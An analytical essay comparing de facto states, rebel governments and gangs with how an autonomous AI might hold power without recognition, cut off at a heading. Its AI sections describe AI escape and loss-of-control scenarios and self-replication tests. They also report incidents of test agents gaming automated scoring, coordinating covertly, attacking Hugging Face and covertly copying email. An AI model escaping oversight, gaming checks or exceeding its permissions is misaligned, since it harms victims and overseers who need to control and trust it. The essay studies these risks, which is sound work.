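# De facto states and unrecognized authorities as models for an AI exercising power without recognition

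## What de facto states and unrecognized authorities are

A de facto state controls a territory and its population and seeks independence, but few or no governments recognize it as a state. Well-known examples are Abkhazia on the Black Sea, Northern Cyprus, Somaliland in the Horn of Africa, and Transnistria, a strip of land between Moldova and Ukraine. Each has its own government, courts, taxes and armed forces, but most other governments treat it as part of an existing country, which scholars call the parent state. Abkhazia's parent state is Georgia, Northern Cyprus's is Cyprus, Somaliland's is Somalia, and Transnistria's is Moldova.

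De facto states are one kind of unrecognized authority, a body that rules people without being accepted as their lawful government. Others include rebel armies that administer towns and gangs that settle disputes and collect fees in a city district. An artificial intelligence (AI) system that ran its own affairs outside the control of any person, company or state would start from a similar position, with some power but no legal standing.

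Recognition is a state's formal acceptance of an entity as a state, or of a regime as a state's government. A state can be recognized even when its government is not. When the Taliban took Kabul in 2021, Afghanistan remained a state and kept its seat at the United Nations (UN), but for almost four years no government recognized the Taliban as the country's government.

### Statehood in law and in fact

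The usual legal test of statehood comes from a regional treaty. Governments of the Americas concluded the *Montevideo Convention on Rights and Duties of States* (1933) at their seventh international conference, and it came into force a year later. Under Article 1, a state should have four things:

- a permanent population
- a defined territory
- a government
- the capacity to enter into relations with other states

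The treaty binds only its parties, but lawyers elsewhere use the same list. The American Society of International Law's note *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* describes the list as the generally accepted standard definition.

Lawyers disagree about what recognition adds to these four criteria. On the declaratory view, an entity that meets them is already a state, and recognition only acknowledges the fact. On the constitutive view, an entity becomes a state only when other states recognize it.

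The Montevideo *Convention on Rights and Duties of States* takes the declaratory side. Under Article 3, a state exists politically whether or not other states recognize it, and it may defend itself even before they do. Under Article 4, a state's rights do not depend on its power to enforce them, and under Article 6, recognition is unconditional and irrevocable.

Governments have not behaved that way. More than eighty UN members have at some time recognized Western Sahara, the former Spanish colony that Morocco also claims, and several later suspended or withdrew their recognition. Governments also refuse recognition for reasons unrelated to the four criteria. The Montevideo treaty itself, as ASIL notes, obliges its parties not to recognize territorial gains made by force. When Turkish Cypriot leaders declared independence in 1983, nine years after a Turkish invasion, the UN Security Council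 called on all states not to recognize the new republic, and only Turkey has done so. An entity can therefore have a population, a territory, a government and a foreign ministry and still go unrecognized for decades. Its best legal argument is the declaratory view, but the constitutive view is a better guide to how banks, border guards and foreign ministries will treat it.

Robert Jackson and Carl Rosberg (1982), in *Why Africa's Weak States Persist*, offered a way around this dispute by dividing statehood in two. Empirical statehood is a government's actual ability to get people to follow its orders across the territory it claims. Juridical statehood is the legal standing that other states uphold. Jackson and Rosberg wanted to explain why African countries whose governments had lost control of large regions did not break up or disappear. They argued that neighbours and international organizations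 kept treating those countries as states regardless of the loss of control.

A quasi-state has juridical statehood but little empirical statehood. A de facto state has the opposite combination and is less secure. Other governments keep a quasi-state in existence with little effort from its rulers, whereas the rulers of a de facto state have to maintain control themselves or find someone to help them.

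### How scholars define the de facto state

Scott Pegg started the academic study of de facto states with *International Society and the De Facto State* (1998). *Four Problems of De Facto State Studies* (Kosienkowski, 2022) reproduces his definition in full. It requires an organized political leadership that rose to power at least partly through its own local capacity, has popular support, and can provide government services to a given population in a specific territory, which it controls effectively "for a significant time". The de facto state must also regard itself as capable of relations with other states and seek full constitutional independence and widespread recognition as a sovereign state.

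This is a good description and a poor counting rule. Nobody can readily say how much popular support Abkhazia's government had in 1994, or how long a "significant time" is. Adrian Florea (2017), in *De Facto States*, needed a definition that a researcher could apply to every candidate since the Second World War, and he used seven conditions. The entity:

1. belongs to a recognized country, or is under its administration, and is not a colonial possession;
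2. seeks some degree of separation from that country, and has declared independence or shown that it wants it, for instance through a referendum;
3. has military control over at least part of a territory with a permanent population;
4. does not have the central government's approval;
5. performs at least basic functions of government;
6. lacks international legal sovereignty;
7. lasts at least 24 months.

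Florea's definition drops the requirements of popular support and local capacity, and replaces the vague time condition with a specific duration. The first condition excludes anti-colonial movements, and the fourth excludes regions whose autonomy the central government has granted. Florea found 34 cases between 1945 and 2011, which he used to study why some de facto states survive and others disappear.

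Which entities count as de facto states depends on the definition. The De Facto State Research Unit's *Dataset on De Facto States (1945-2017)* (2024), hosted by the University of Tartu in Estonia, comes from a doctoral thesis. In *Contested states*, Kursani (2020) defines his subject as an independent state outside the UN that another state claims. He checks whether each candidate meets the four Montevideo criteria, is outside the UN, is contested by another state, and has claimed independence openly or by implication. Because implied claims count, Taiwan qualifies even though its government has never formally declared independence. Kursani sets no minimum lifespan or share of territory, and thirty entities since 1945 meet his definition.

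Three cases show what hangs on the wording.

The South Moluccas, a group of islands in eastern Indonesia, declared independence in April 1950. They had a cabinet, a police force and a parliament of 75 members, but Indonesian troops ended the republic that November. Kursani's list includes the republic, though it lasted far less than Florea's 24-month minimum. A list with a two-year threshold leaves out entities that an army crushed in their first months, so any survival rate computed from it will overstate a newly declared state's prospects.

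Nina Caspersen counts an entity as a de facto state only if it controls at least two-thirds of the territory it claims, including the main city. Western Sahara's independence movement, the Polisario Front, has held only about 15 to 20 percent. According to Kosienkowski, Kursani objects that no theory gives us reason to expect an entity with less than two-thirds to behave differently from one with more, and he counts Western Sahara as a de facto state. His objection is stronger against the two-thirds figure than against the idea that the extent of control matters, since a movement without the main city has fewer people to govern and tax.

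The Gagauz Republic, in southern Moldova, is the hardest of the three to classify. In the early 1990s it had a president and an armed battalion that kept Moldovan forces out, but its leaders kept paying taxes to Moldova. Mylonas (2019), building mostly on Florea's work, includes it among the de facto states that have disappeared. Kursani excludes it, partly because its leaders wanted autonomy within Moldova rather than a country of their own.

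Kosienkowski, who has studied the Gagauz case in detail, agrees about what the leaders wanted but would drop the condition that an entity must seek independence. He argues that under this condition Transnistria, South Ossetia and the Serb republic in 1990s Croatia would also have to be excluded, because their leaders pursued other goals, such as joining another state or gaining a better status within the parent state. Goals also change over time, and the declared goal may not be the real one.

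Dropping the independence condition makes the definition too broad. The shortest definition in use, from the Estonian scholar Raul Toomla, covers any entity that meets the Montevideo criteria but lacks recognition. Taken literally, it includes the zone that the FARC guerrillas ran in Colombia and the part of Angola under the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi, though hardly anyone in the field calls these de facto states. The independence condition is worth keeping because it distinguishes cases like Somaliland from a rebel army advancing on the capital, provided it is read as a claim the leaders make in public and not as a finding about their private aims.

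Even the requirement of a capacity to enter into relations with other states can be easy to meet. Anjouan, an island that broke away from the Comoros in 1997, had no foreign ministry, but Kursani accepted its negotiations with the Comorian government as sufficient evidence of this capacity. He dates the end of its de facto statehood to 2000, when its leaders signed away independence, while Florea dates it to 2008.

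The totals therefore differ. Mylonas counted 25 surviving de facto states and more than ten that no longer existed. A year later Kursani counted thirty in all, fewer than fifteen of which still existed. When Kosienkowski sent a journal an article that named thirteen present-day cases, his two reviewers agreed on only five: Abkhazia, Northern Cyprus, Somaliland, Transnistria and Nagorno-Karabakh, the Armenian-populated enclave that Azerbaijan retook in 2023.

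Scholars agree more on what to call de facto states than on which entities to list as such. Some write of contested states, unrecognized states or para-states, but a Polish review of the literature, *Państwa de facto* (2025), finds "de facto state" the most suitable term because it is common, neutral and widely applicable. It also finds too few comparative studies of cases outside the former Soviet Union. This is a reason to be cautious about general claims, since Russia backs several of the best-studied de facto states.

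### What recognition brings

Recognition gives access to several separate benefits, and an unrecognized entity can obtain some of them by other means.

The most visible benefit that de facto states lack is a seat at the UN. Under the UN Charter, a state can join only if the Security Council recommends it and the General Assembly votes to admit it, so any of the five permanent Council members can block an applicant. Palestine has come nearest to membership, as a non-member observer state since 2012.

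Treaties are easier, because two parties can sign an agreement whether or not other states recognize them. De facto states regularly sign ceasefires and trade arrangements, sometimes with the parent state. In the 1990s Moldova accepted that Transnistria could maintain its own economic, scientific and cultural contacts abroad. Most worldwide treaties are open only to states, but a few also admit other parties. The World Trade Organization, for example, admits separate customs territories, and Taiwan joined as one in 2002.

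Loans on normal terms depend on membership in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, which lend to their members. Kosovo, which declared independence from Serbia in 2008, joined both in 2009 without a UN seat because states with a large share of the votes had recognized it. Its case shows that partial recognition can be enough, but not that an entity can do without any. Where nearly all governments refuse recognition, the main outside lender or donor is usually a patron state, which supplies protection, money or access to the world in return for influence.

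Lack of recognition also affects international banking. The identifier that routes an international transfer to a bank includes a two-letter country code, normally taken from a list that the International Organization for Standardization maintains in line with UN naming. Kosovo's banks use a provisional code, XK, that is not on the official list. Turkish Cypriot banks connect to the international system through Turkey. Money can therefore move in and out without recognition, but only through an intermediary that can charge for the service or cut it off.

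Any authority can print passports, but their value depends on whether other countries' border officials accept them. Nearly all countries accept Taiwan's, while only a small number accept Somaliland's. People often get around this by taking a second citizenship. Many Abkhaz travel on Russian passports, and many Turkish Cypriots hold passports of the Republic of Cyprus, the state their leaders seceded from.

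Legal protection against attack is the hardest to replace. The UN Charter forbids states to use force in their international relations against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state, and preserves UN members' right of self-defence. Most governments regard a parent state that sends its army into a breakaway region as acting inside its own borders. Some lawyers hold that the ban on force also covers de facto states once a ceasefire line has held for long enough, and an inquiry for the European Union into the 2008 war in Georgia applied the ban to the fighting between Georgia and South Ossetia. That view remains contested. However, the minimum rules of the 1949 Geneva Conventions on the treatment of prisoners and civilians apply in internal conflicts whatever the legal status of the parties.

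Kursani describes a post-1945 consensus that a state's borders become "sacred" once the state has universal recognition. This consensus works against de facto states because it protects the parent state's borders, which include the territory they control. Soldiers and weapons from a patron may deter an attack on a de facto state, but they cannot create a general expectation among governments that such an attack would be unlawful.

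### Other authorities without recognition

Two questions sort the remaining kinds of unrecognized authority: does it claim territory, and does it want to be a state?

| | Wants a state of its own | Does not want a separate state |
|---|---|---|
| Claims territory | De facto states; secessionists who operate underground; many governments-in-exile | Rebels who want to rule the whole country; regions that want autonomy; gangs that hold a district |
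| Claims no territory | Almost no cases | Prison gangs; mafias that regulate a trade |

Claiming territory is different from controlling it, and the difference matters most in the upper left of the table. The Naga movement in north-east India has had a prime minister, a parliament and a constitution, and its factions collect taxes, but it operates underground in land that India controls. Governments-in-exile claim a country from outside it. *Bootstrapping sovereignty* (2026) groups them with de facto states as "sovereignty claimants". This fits their diplomacy, since both ask other governments to accept a claim, but not their daily work, because a government-in-exile has few or no people at home to police, tax or feed.

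Rebels such as Savimbi instead want foreign governments to recognize them as the government of an existing state. If they capture the capital, they may inherit the state's UN seat, debts and embassies.

Autonomous regions can look almost exactly like de facto states. Puntland, Somaliland's neighbour, has a president, a legislature and its own forces, and it deals directly with the United States on police training and with Gulf states on trade. Its leaders have never declared independence and want a place within a federal Somalia, so the Somali government has much less reason to treat Puntland's foreign contacts as a threat. The Kurdish-led administration that formed in northern Syria during the civil war also declared autonomy rather than independence in 2014.

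A gang that controls a district may set rules there and punish those who break them, but the state is also present. Gangs don't seek independence or control of the national government, and they usually gain nothing from claiming statehood. Some armed organizations go further and join the government without replacing it. The standard example of such a hybrid actor is Hezbollah in Lebanon, which has held seats in parliament and cabinet while keeping its own armed force.

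Neither question identifies puppet states, which their sponsors present as independent although an outside power makes their decisions. Pegg's condition of local capacity would exclude them. Kursani's definition sets no limit on outside influence, so in his material he accepts that the East Turkestan Republic of the 1940s, in what is now north-west China, had its own government. One historian he cites, however, places the real power in the Soviet consulate.

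The bottom row of the table has few entries because the Montevideo test requires a state to have territory. The Sovereign Order of Malta, a Catholic religious order that once ruled the island, has diplomatic relations with more than a hundred states but holds little more than a few buildings in Rome. It claims sovereignty without claiming to be a state, and it owes its standing to centuries of history. Prison gangs and mafias are more typical. They have power because people expect to need their protection or to fall within their reach, and they can exercise that power without drawing a border.

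## What it would mean for an AI to hold power without recognition

An AI system has no homeland to claim, so one that held power would at first look more like a mafia than like Somaliland. The test case is an autonomous AI, meaning a system that pursues its own course over long periods and is not under the effective control of any person, company or state. Effective control means actual power over a territory or an organization, with or without a legal right to it.

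Policy researchers call a similar condition "loss of control". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) takes its definition from the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A UN scientific panel set a lower threshold in September 2026. It is met when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, according to the Hindustan Times (*'Significant loss of control'*).

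Both definitions describe what people can no longer do to the AI, but not whether it has any power over them. A program running on forgotten servers could be beyond human control for years and govern nobody. To hold power, a system would also need people or organizations that regularly follow its decisions, or arrange their affairs around them, for longer than a single task. It would hold that power without recognition because AI systems have no standing of their own in international law, and foreign ministries have no procedure for giving them any.

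None of this assumes that the system has a mind. One can ask who can stop a system, and who complies with it, without settling what goes on inside it. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) fairly objects that the word "rogue" is an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues, but these questions don't require treating the system as a person.

### Three forms

**An AI on unauthorized machines.** In this form, an AI system runs on computers that nobody has authorized it to use. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, separates breaking into a system and breaking out of containment, which have both happened, from full escape and insider infiltration, which remain hypothetical. This form would be a lasting full escape. Its nearest political counterpart is an armed group holding territory inside someone else's country, but the AI would not control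 the territory where its machines are, and the host state's police could enter the building. Secrecy would protect the system for a while but also limit its power, because people cannot knowingly obey an authority they have never heard of.

**An AI inside an organization.** A company or ministry has lawfully installed an AI system and its managers still sign the documents, but in practice the staff no longer direct the system. This can happen without anyone planning it. Gruetzemacher classes it as accidental loss of control when people depend on AI for so long that they lose skills, lose control over infrastructure, or cannot collectively decide to switch the systems off. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, also think a gradual loss is more likely than a sudden one. In Jackson and Rosberg's terms, the ministry would keep the juridical side of authority and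 the AI would have the empirical side.

Heavy use alone does not give an AI system power without recognition. *Analysis of the Relation between Artificial Intelligence and Failed States* (Mahmoudi and Moradinasab, 2024) cites the example of a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud, which a court in The Hague halted in 2020. The system affected people's lives, but a judge could stop it, so it had no power of its own. The hard cases would be offices where switching the system off is formally simple but nobody left knows how to do the work without it.

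An AI with human agents has power through people who sign, hire, speak or use force on its behalf, and it may be fully entitled to use the machines it runs on. It is hard to tell who directs whom. An executive who follows an AI's advice every day may be its agent or just a customer who finds the advice useful. If she can change its goals or replace it with another product, she is still in charge. Courts have had to consider a similar question about armed groups with a foreign sponsor.

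The forms can overlap. An AI inside a company might start acting through the company's staff, and an AI on unauthorized machines would probably need human agents soon.

### What an AI would need

Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would depend on: data centres, networks, power supply, production and autonomous robots. It would need all five to function globally, but some of them could be enough for it to survive locally. Gruetzemacher intends the list to help governments decide what to cut off. An AI that exercised power over people would also need money, people to act for it, and someone with legal standing.

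| | On unauthorized machines | Inside an organization | With human agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | Other people's, until they notice | The organization's | Its owner's, or what its agents own or rent |
| Electricity | The machine owners pay | The organization pays | The owner or the agents pay |
| Money | Needed for whatever it cannot simply use | The organization's budget | Needed for agents who expect pay |
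| People who act for it | Few at first, more as equipment fails | Staff who carry out its decisions | Its main means of acting |
| Legal standing | None | The organization's | The agents' own |

Of the things an AI needs, a host state can most directly deny it hardware and electricity. The rulers of a de facto state control the territory where their power stations stand, whereas an AI runs in data centres, which have an owner, a grid connection and a street address. But other people depend on the same grid and machines. Gruetzemacher's most severe response to an AI that works against human control is to shut down critical infrastructure and accept catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse. An AI inside a pensions ministry would be harder to remove than one on unauthorized machines, because switching it off might also stop pension payments.

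Legal standing is a less obvious need. Someone has to sign the lease, hold the bank account and answer a lawsuit. An AI would have to rely on a person or company to do this, which would make it as dependent on an intermediary as the Turkish Cypriot banks. A court could also order the intermediary to stop, even if the court had no way of addressing the AI.

### Earlier comparisons with non-state actors

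Published work has barely developed the comparison between AI and de facto states. Most writing on AI and armed groups is about groups that use AI. Brookings' *Cascading chaos*, for example, discusses AI as a source of disinformation for such groups. Fewer works compare AI itself with non-state actors.

Mahmoudi and Moradinasab come closest to describing an AI that holds power without recognition. They observe that states fail when they lose effective control and can no longer meet their obligations, and that rebel groups have often caused this. They argue that AI could have the same effect on all states, rather than a few, because it is autonomous and hard for governments to control. They ask the reader to suppose that an AI had de facto control of a territory, as the Taliban did, though they note that AI makes no claim to statehood. They add that the UN Security Council has referred to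 the responsibility of rebel groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and they predict that the law will need to treat AI similarly.

Their argument has a gap. They also say that a state, a company or a person always stands behind an AI. If so, today's AI resembles a weapon or an employee more than a rebel army with its own command. Their examples fit that reading. Amazon's recruitment software favoured men, and a Wisconsin judge used a risk-scoring program in sentencing. In each case an institution chose to use the tool. Neither example shows how an AI would come to control territory, let alone how every state would fail.

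Talimonchik (2021), in *The Prospects for the Recognition of the International Legal Personality of Artificial Intelligence*, considers companies the closest counterpart to AI in international law. A company is a legal fiction with rights and duties separate from those of its founders. Only states can confer international legal personality, by treaty or by custom. They might grant AI systems the rights of legal entities one country at a time until a custom formed, or reach a common position through international organizations.

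Rebels take control first and may gain legal status later, whereas a company gains legal status first and any power later. An AI inside an organization would fit neither pattern well, because it would use legal status granted to somebody else.

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) focuses on how institutions behave rather than on legal status. People treated corporations as actors when they negotiated with them, regulated them and felt constrained by them. The paper argues that institutions already treat AI systems as actors too, and that the important fact for policy is that other actors cannot ignore the systems' decisions. This describes an AI inside a ministry better than the rebel comparison does, but it is too weak a test for autonomous AI, because a bank's lending system may be impossible for borrowers to ignore and still do exactly what the bank wants.

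Researchers disagree about whether governments could deter an autonomous AI. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that even the harshest authoritarian state cannot threaten or compel AI agents into compliance. If so, an AI differs sharply from rebels, who can fear prison or death. Gruetzemacher expects some deterrence, because a system that weighed its chances of taking control would face more uncertainty if societies had prepared well. I find Gruetzemacher's view more convincing for a system that plans ahead. Even if a government cannot deter the AI itself, it can cut the system off or threaten its human agents.

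International relations scholars have approached the subject through moral responsibility. *AI and the future of IR* discusses "synthetic" agents alongside individual people and institutions, and argues that AI systems are not currently moral agents. Such a system could still exercise power, and people would then be obeying something that nobody could sensibly blame.

### How far AI systems have come

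The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested some of the relevant skills in *RepliBench* (2025). It divided self-replication, in which an AI sets up running copies of itself without human help, into component tasks. Five models succeeded at many of these tasks but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time. Passing separate tests under controlled conditions does not show that a system could complete the whole sequence while owners and police tried to stop it. The models are also well out of date now, so the results are a poor guide to current systems. Their trouble with identity checks is still an early sign of how much legal standing matters.

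The nonprofit evaluator METR judged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that AI companies' internal agents could plausibly start small deployments without human knowledge or permission but could not make them highly robust. METR expected that limit to weaken within months.

OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test in which each AI agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. In July 2026, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that before she joined the investigation, she had expected a few separate breakouts. Shivam, in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate and hack Hugging Face*, explains that the agents were originally only trying to get around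 the test's automated scoring.

The agents also developed a division of labour. One issued hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those posted while it was active, and agents that received assignments often delegated parts of them. In a sample of 30 agents' records, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. This is organization, and perhaps rudimentary leadership, but every known follower was another AI agent in the same company's tests, whereas a rebel commander has to win compliance from people with their own families, fears and interests.

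The Indian Express, in *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, reports that the unauthorized activity went on for two months before anyone realized what the agents were doing, and that the agents gained access to a cluster of OpenAI's own computers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called this a significant loss of control. He is right by the UN panel's definition, at least for the period before OpenAI noticed. The stricter definition fits less well, because OpenAI acted to contain the agents within days of detecting suspicious activity, and nothing suggests that control was nearly impossible to regain.

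METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account, but OpenAI set its terms and restricted it to the week of the attack. The investigators used AI models to analyse the records, and METR's chief scientist told the Indian Express that this analysis was often too credulous about the agents' reasoning.

Even on the most alarming reading, the agents did not govern anyone. They used OpenAI's hardware and electricity, and no population paid them, obeyed them or looked to them for protection. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* reports that Hugging Face responded as the victim of a crime and alerted the FBI. In September a US Senate subcommittee treated the incident as a homeland security matter at a hearing where METR's president testified (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the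 U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

Other incidents were smaller. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describes a UK evaluation in which agents took unauthorized actions online. In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient but never ran them. Both incidents matter for safety, but neither involved lasting control over an organization.

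Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers (*Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, International Business Times UK). The swarm would then control an enormous amount of hardware without authorization, but it would have power over people only if it used that hardware to make them comply, for instance by threatening further damage.

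People may also credit an AI with power it does not have. When outages hit Microsoft, the US aviation regulator, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase in November 2026, the US homeland security secretary repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. He also said he was 98 per cent certain the outages were not cyberattacks. Investigators linked the aviation disruption to a router installation, JPMorgan Chase reported a software bug, and Microsoft blamed a network-capacity problem.

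## How armed groups and gangs govern people

Rulers with no legal title have to give people other reasons to obey them. Fear usually comes first, because armed men can hurt anyone who refuses. But ruling by fear alone requires watching every household, and people who expect to lose everything hide their goods, stop working or leave. Armed groups that last tend to take a predictable share instead of everything, keep other armed men away and settle quarrels. Some also persuade people that they have a right to rule.

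### Olson's stationary bandit

The best-known explanation of how plunder turns into government comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). Olson had been reading about China in the 1920s, when warlords held much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed people heavily but also hunted down bandits and defeated the army of a roving bandit called White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, and Olson wondered why they would prefer a thief who stayed to one who left.

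A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because the next bandit will take whatever he leaves. His victims then have little reason to produce anything. A stationary bandit stays in one area and lets nobody else steal there. He does better by taking only part of what people produce, because they then keep producing.

Suppose a village plants enough grain to harvest 100 sacks when it expects no tax, and one sack less for every percentage point of tax it expects.

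| Tax rate | Harvest | Ruler takes | Farmers keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75 | about 19 | about 56 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 25 | about 19 | about 6 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An armed band arrives just after an untaxed harvest of 100 sacks. If it seizes everything, it gets 100 sacks and nothing in later years. If it takes half, it gets 50 sacks now and 25 from each later harvest. Counting this harvest as the first, it will have collected 100 sacks by the third and more than that by the fourth. A leader who expects to be driven out within two years therefore gains more by plundering the village, while one who expects to stay for ten gains more by taxing it.

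The same leader has a reason to protect the farmers. Suppose raiders would carry off 20 of the 50 sacks each year, and guards would cost 8. The leader collects half of the 20 sacks the guards save, so he gains 10 and hires them. He would not hire them for 12 sacks, even though the village as a whole would still gain. Olson's general rule is that a ruler who receives a third of any increase in income will spend on public goods until his last dollar adds only three dollars to that income. A bandit who plans to leave before the next harvest gains nothing from guards.

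A ruler's restraint depends on how long he expects to last. In Olson's account, an autocrat who cares only about the coming year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield that year. He will also repudiate his debts and print money. He may promise not to do these things, but no court can enforce the promise, so his subjects invest less than they would under a government that courts could restrain.

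Olson also explains why people put up with a ruler who takes far more than he spends on them. Anyone who joins a revolt bears the risk personally, but everyone shares the gain. Each person therefore has reason to let others go first, so the ruler can survive even if nearly all his subjects would be better off without him.

The economist Tyler Cowen objected in *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006) that Olson treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximizer, whereas Stalin and Mao were stationary and did not behave like one. Olson does allow for autocrats who spend what they take on armies and prestige, but these rulers still need their subjects to produce. His theory predicts restraint only from a ruler who wants something that people will supply more of if he leaves them enough.

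### A test in eastern Congo

Congo's central government has lost direct control of large areas in the east of the country since the 1990s, and rebels, militias and even units of the national army have taxed villages and mines there. Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, tested the theory in this region by using two jumps in mineral prices to find out when armed groups settle in one place.

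His ten surveyors reconstructed the history of 239 villages and 411 mining sites, year by year from 1995 to 2013. They spent a week in each village, training local people who knew its past and interviewing six to eight randomly chosen households in private. They then compared the accounts at a day-long meeting. People may misremember events from up to twenty years earlier, but they are unlikely to forget who ran their village.

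Coltan, an ore used in electronics, is easier to tax than gold because it is bulky. A coltan miner produces about 20 kilograms a day and porters carry it out in heavy bags, so an armed group can stop them on the path and tax each load. A gold miner produces between one and ten grams, which he can hide or even swallow.

In 2000, a surge in demand linked to Sony's PlayStation 2 raised the price of coltan from $90 to $590 a kilogram, but the price collapsed at the end of the year. Gold rose after 2006 and by 2012 cost up to six times as much. Sánchez de la Sierra used US prices for both minerals because armed groups in Congo could influence local prices but had little effect on American ones.

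When the price of coltan rose, armed groups took control of coltan mines, taxed the output and protected the miners. When the price of gold rose, they settled in the villages where miners' families spent the money, on average a ten-hour walk from the mine, and charged miners for permits to work. Doubling the price of coltan raised an index of taxation, control and protection at the mines by 0.16 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much places typically differ), and doubling the price of gold raised a similar index in the villages by 0.33. These effects are moderate, but they appeared where Olson's reasoning would predict. The coltan effect, for instance, appeared mainly near airstrips, from which traders flew the ore out.

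Stationary bandits often used violence to establish themselves. In 2000, the share of coltan areas that came under attack rose by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 points in gold areas, as groups fought over the mines.

Higher gold prices also led groups to build more administration. Since they could not tax the gold itself, they taxed food markets and set up offices to collect the money. Higher coltan prices instead led groups in villages near coltan mines to dismantle the offices they already had. Groups seem to have built a bureaucracy only when they had no easier way to raise money.

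The NDC-R, a Congolese militia, shows how extensively an armed group can govern. By 2017 it had 2,377 fighters and administrators, controlled 108 villages and collected a monthly head tax from 38,480 adults. It conducted a census, issued mining permits and charged businesses 10 percent of turnover, a rate it set to compete with the state's. It punished theft and tax evasion through its own legal system, and it had a logo and an anthem.

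Sánchez de la Sierra also asked households whether they had seen each stationary bandit in their village as legitimate. He counted 615 periods of rule by such groups.

| Ruler | Share of periods | Periods in which households saw it as legitimate | Members of the same ethnic group as the village chief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village militia | 18% | 75% | 93% |
| Congolese army units | 26% | 69% | 18–19% |
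| Regional militia | 19% | 20% | 29% |
| Armed groups with outside ties | 37% | 17% | 18–19% |

Local ties help explain why villagers accepted their own militias, but not why they accepted the army. Soldiers ran illegal protection rackets and were mostly outsiders, yet households saw them as legitimate almost as often as they did village militias. A likely reason is that the soldiers wore the uniform of a recognized state.

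People could also benefit from a ruler they did not accept. Sánchez de la Sierra measured welfare by cattle purchases, weddings and the number of people moving into a village. Welfare was 0.24 standard deviations higher under militias and 0.32 higher under army units than in villages with no stationary bandit, while groups with outside ties brought no clear gain. The gain from militias came mainly from the regional ones, which few households saw as legitimate. Armed groups may have chosen villages that were about to prosper, so he also estimated the effect using a 2003 peace agreement under which many groups withdrew. The estimated benefit of militia rule was then larger, at 0.71 standard deviations.

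*On the Ends of the State*, a later study by Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues, tested what happens when a bandit can no longer expect to stay. It looked at villages that rebels had taxed and protected until 2009, when an international military operation made regular taxation there impossible. The study found that the same rebels then plundered those villages violently. Where the government negotiated with rebels instead, this did not happen, but the talks damaged the state's legitimacy and encouraged new rebel groups to form. The rebels' turn to plunder strongly supports Olson's claim about time, because they were the same people before and after the operation.

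### What rebel governments supply

Taxing and guarding a mine is only a small part of governing. In *Rebel Rulers* (2011), quoted in Florea's *Rebel governance in de facto states* (2020), Zachariah Mampilly set three tests for effective rebel governance. A rebel group should be able to police the population, have some way of resolving disputes, and provide other public goods such as health care.

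An armed group need not pay for every service itself. The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, separatists who held much of north-east Sri Lanka until 2009, ran their own courts but, as Florea notes, never provided health care or schooling. According to Mampilly, the Sri Lankan government kept paying teachers and doctors in areas the Tigers held, while the Tigers supervised their work. This allowed the government to claim that it still served its citizens and the Tigers to take some of the credit.

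Ana Arjona's study of wartime Colombia, *Rebelocracy* (2016), adds that civilians can influence how much a group governs. She argues, as Florea notes in an early draft of his article, that an armed group's time horizon determines what kind of order emerges. Groups that expect to stay try to establish rules, while groups under immediate threat often do not. But where a community already has courts or elders that people trust, it can better resist interference, and the group may limit itself to taxes and security. Clan elders gave Somaliland institutions of this kind.

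To measure how much government separatists build, Florea recorded which of ten institutions 40 de facto states had in each year between 1945 and 2016. The ten were an executive, a legislature, courts, a central bank, a foreign affairs office, media, schools, welfare, police and taxation. The average was 6.4. Transnistria had all ten by 1992, whereas Gagauzia never had more than two.

De facto states with lootable minerals, such as gold or diamonds, had about 2.4 fewer institutions than otherwise similar ones. Their leaders could raise money without the population's cooperation. Those with factories or farmland had about 1.5 more. This fits Olson's argument, since a factory can't easily be moved and earns little if the workers leave. But the extra institutions were mainly political bodies and tax systems. Florea found no clear increase in schools, welfare or police, and he suggests leaders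 may have used the income to reward their supporters.

Outside military support had a narrower effect than he expected. He counted five kinds, from weapons to safe havens abroad. Each additional kind was associated with about 0.4 more political institutions, such as courts or a legislature, but had no clear effect on taxation or public services.

Peacekeepers made a larger difference. De facto states that hosted them had about 2.6 more institutions, probably because the peacekeepers kept the parent state's army away. Governments that send peacekeepers to stop a war may therefore help separatists consolidate their rule. Marxist movements built about 2.2 more institutions than others. Divisions among separatists made only regular taxation less likely, perhaps because people resist when several factions demand money.

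Counting institutions doesn't show how well they work. Luhansk, in eastern Ukraine, had a government, a parliament and courts on paper after 2014, but Florea himself describes the parliament as a rubber stamp that seldom met. The results are also correlations, and peacekeepers, for example, may go to places where the front line has already settled and separatists would have built more institutions anyway.

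### Gangs that govern beside a state

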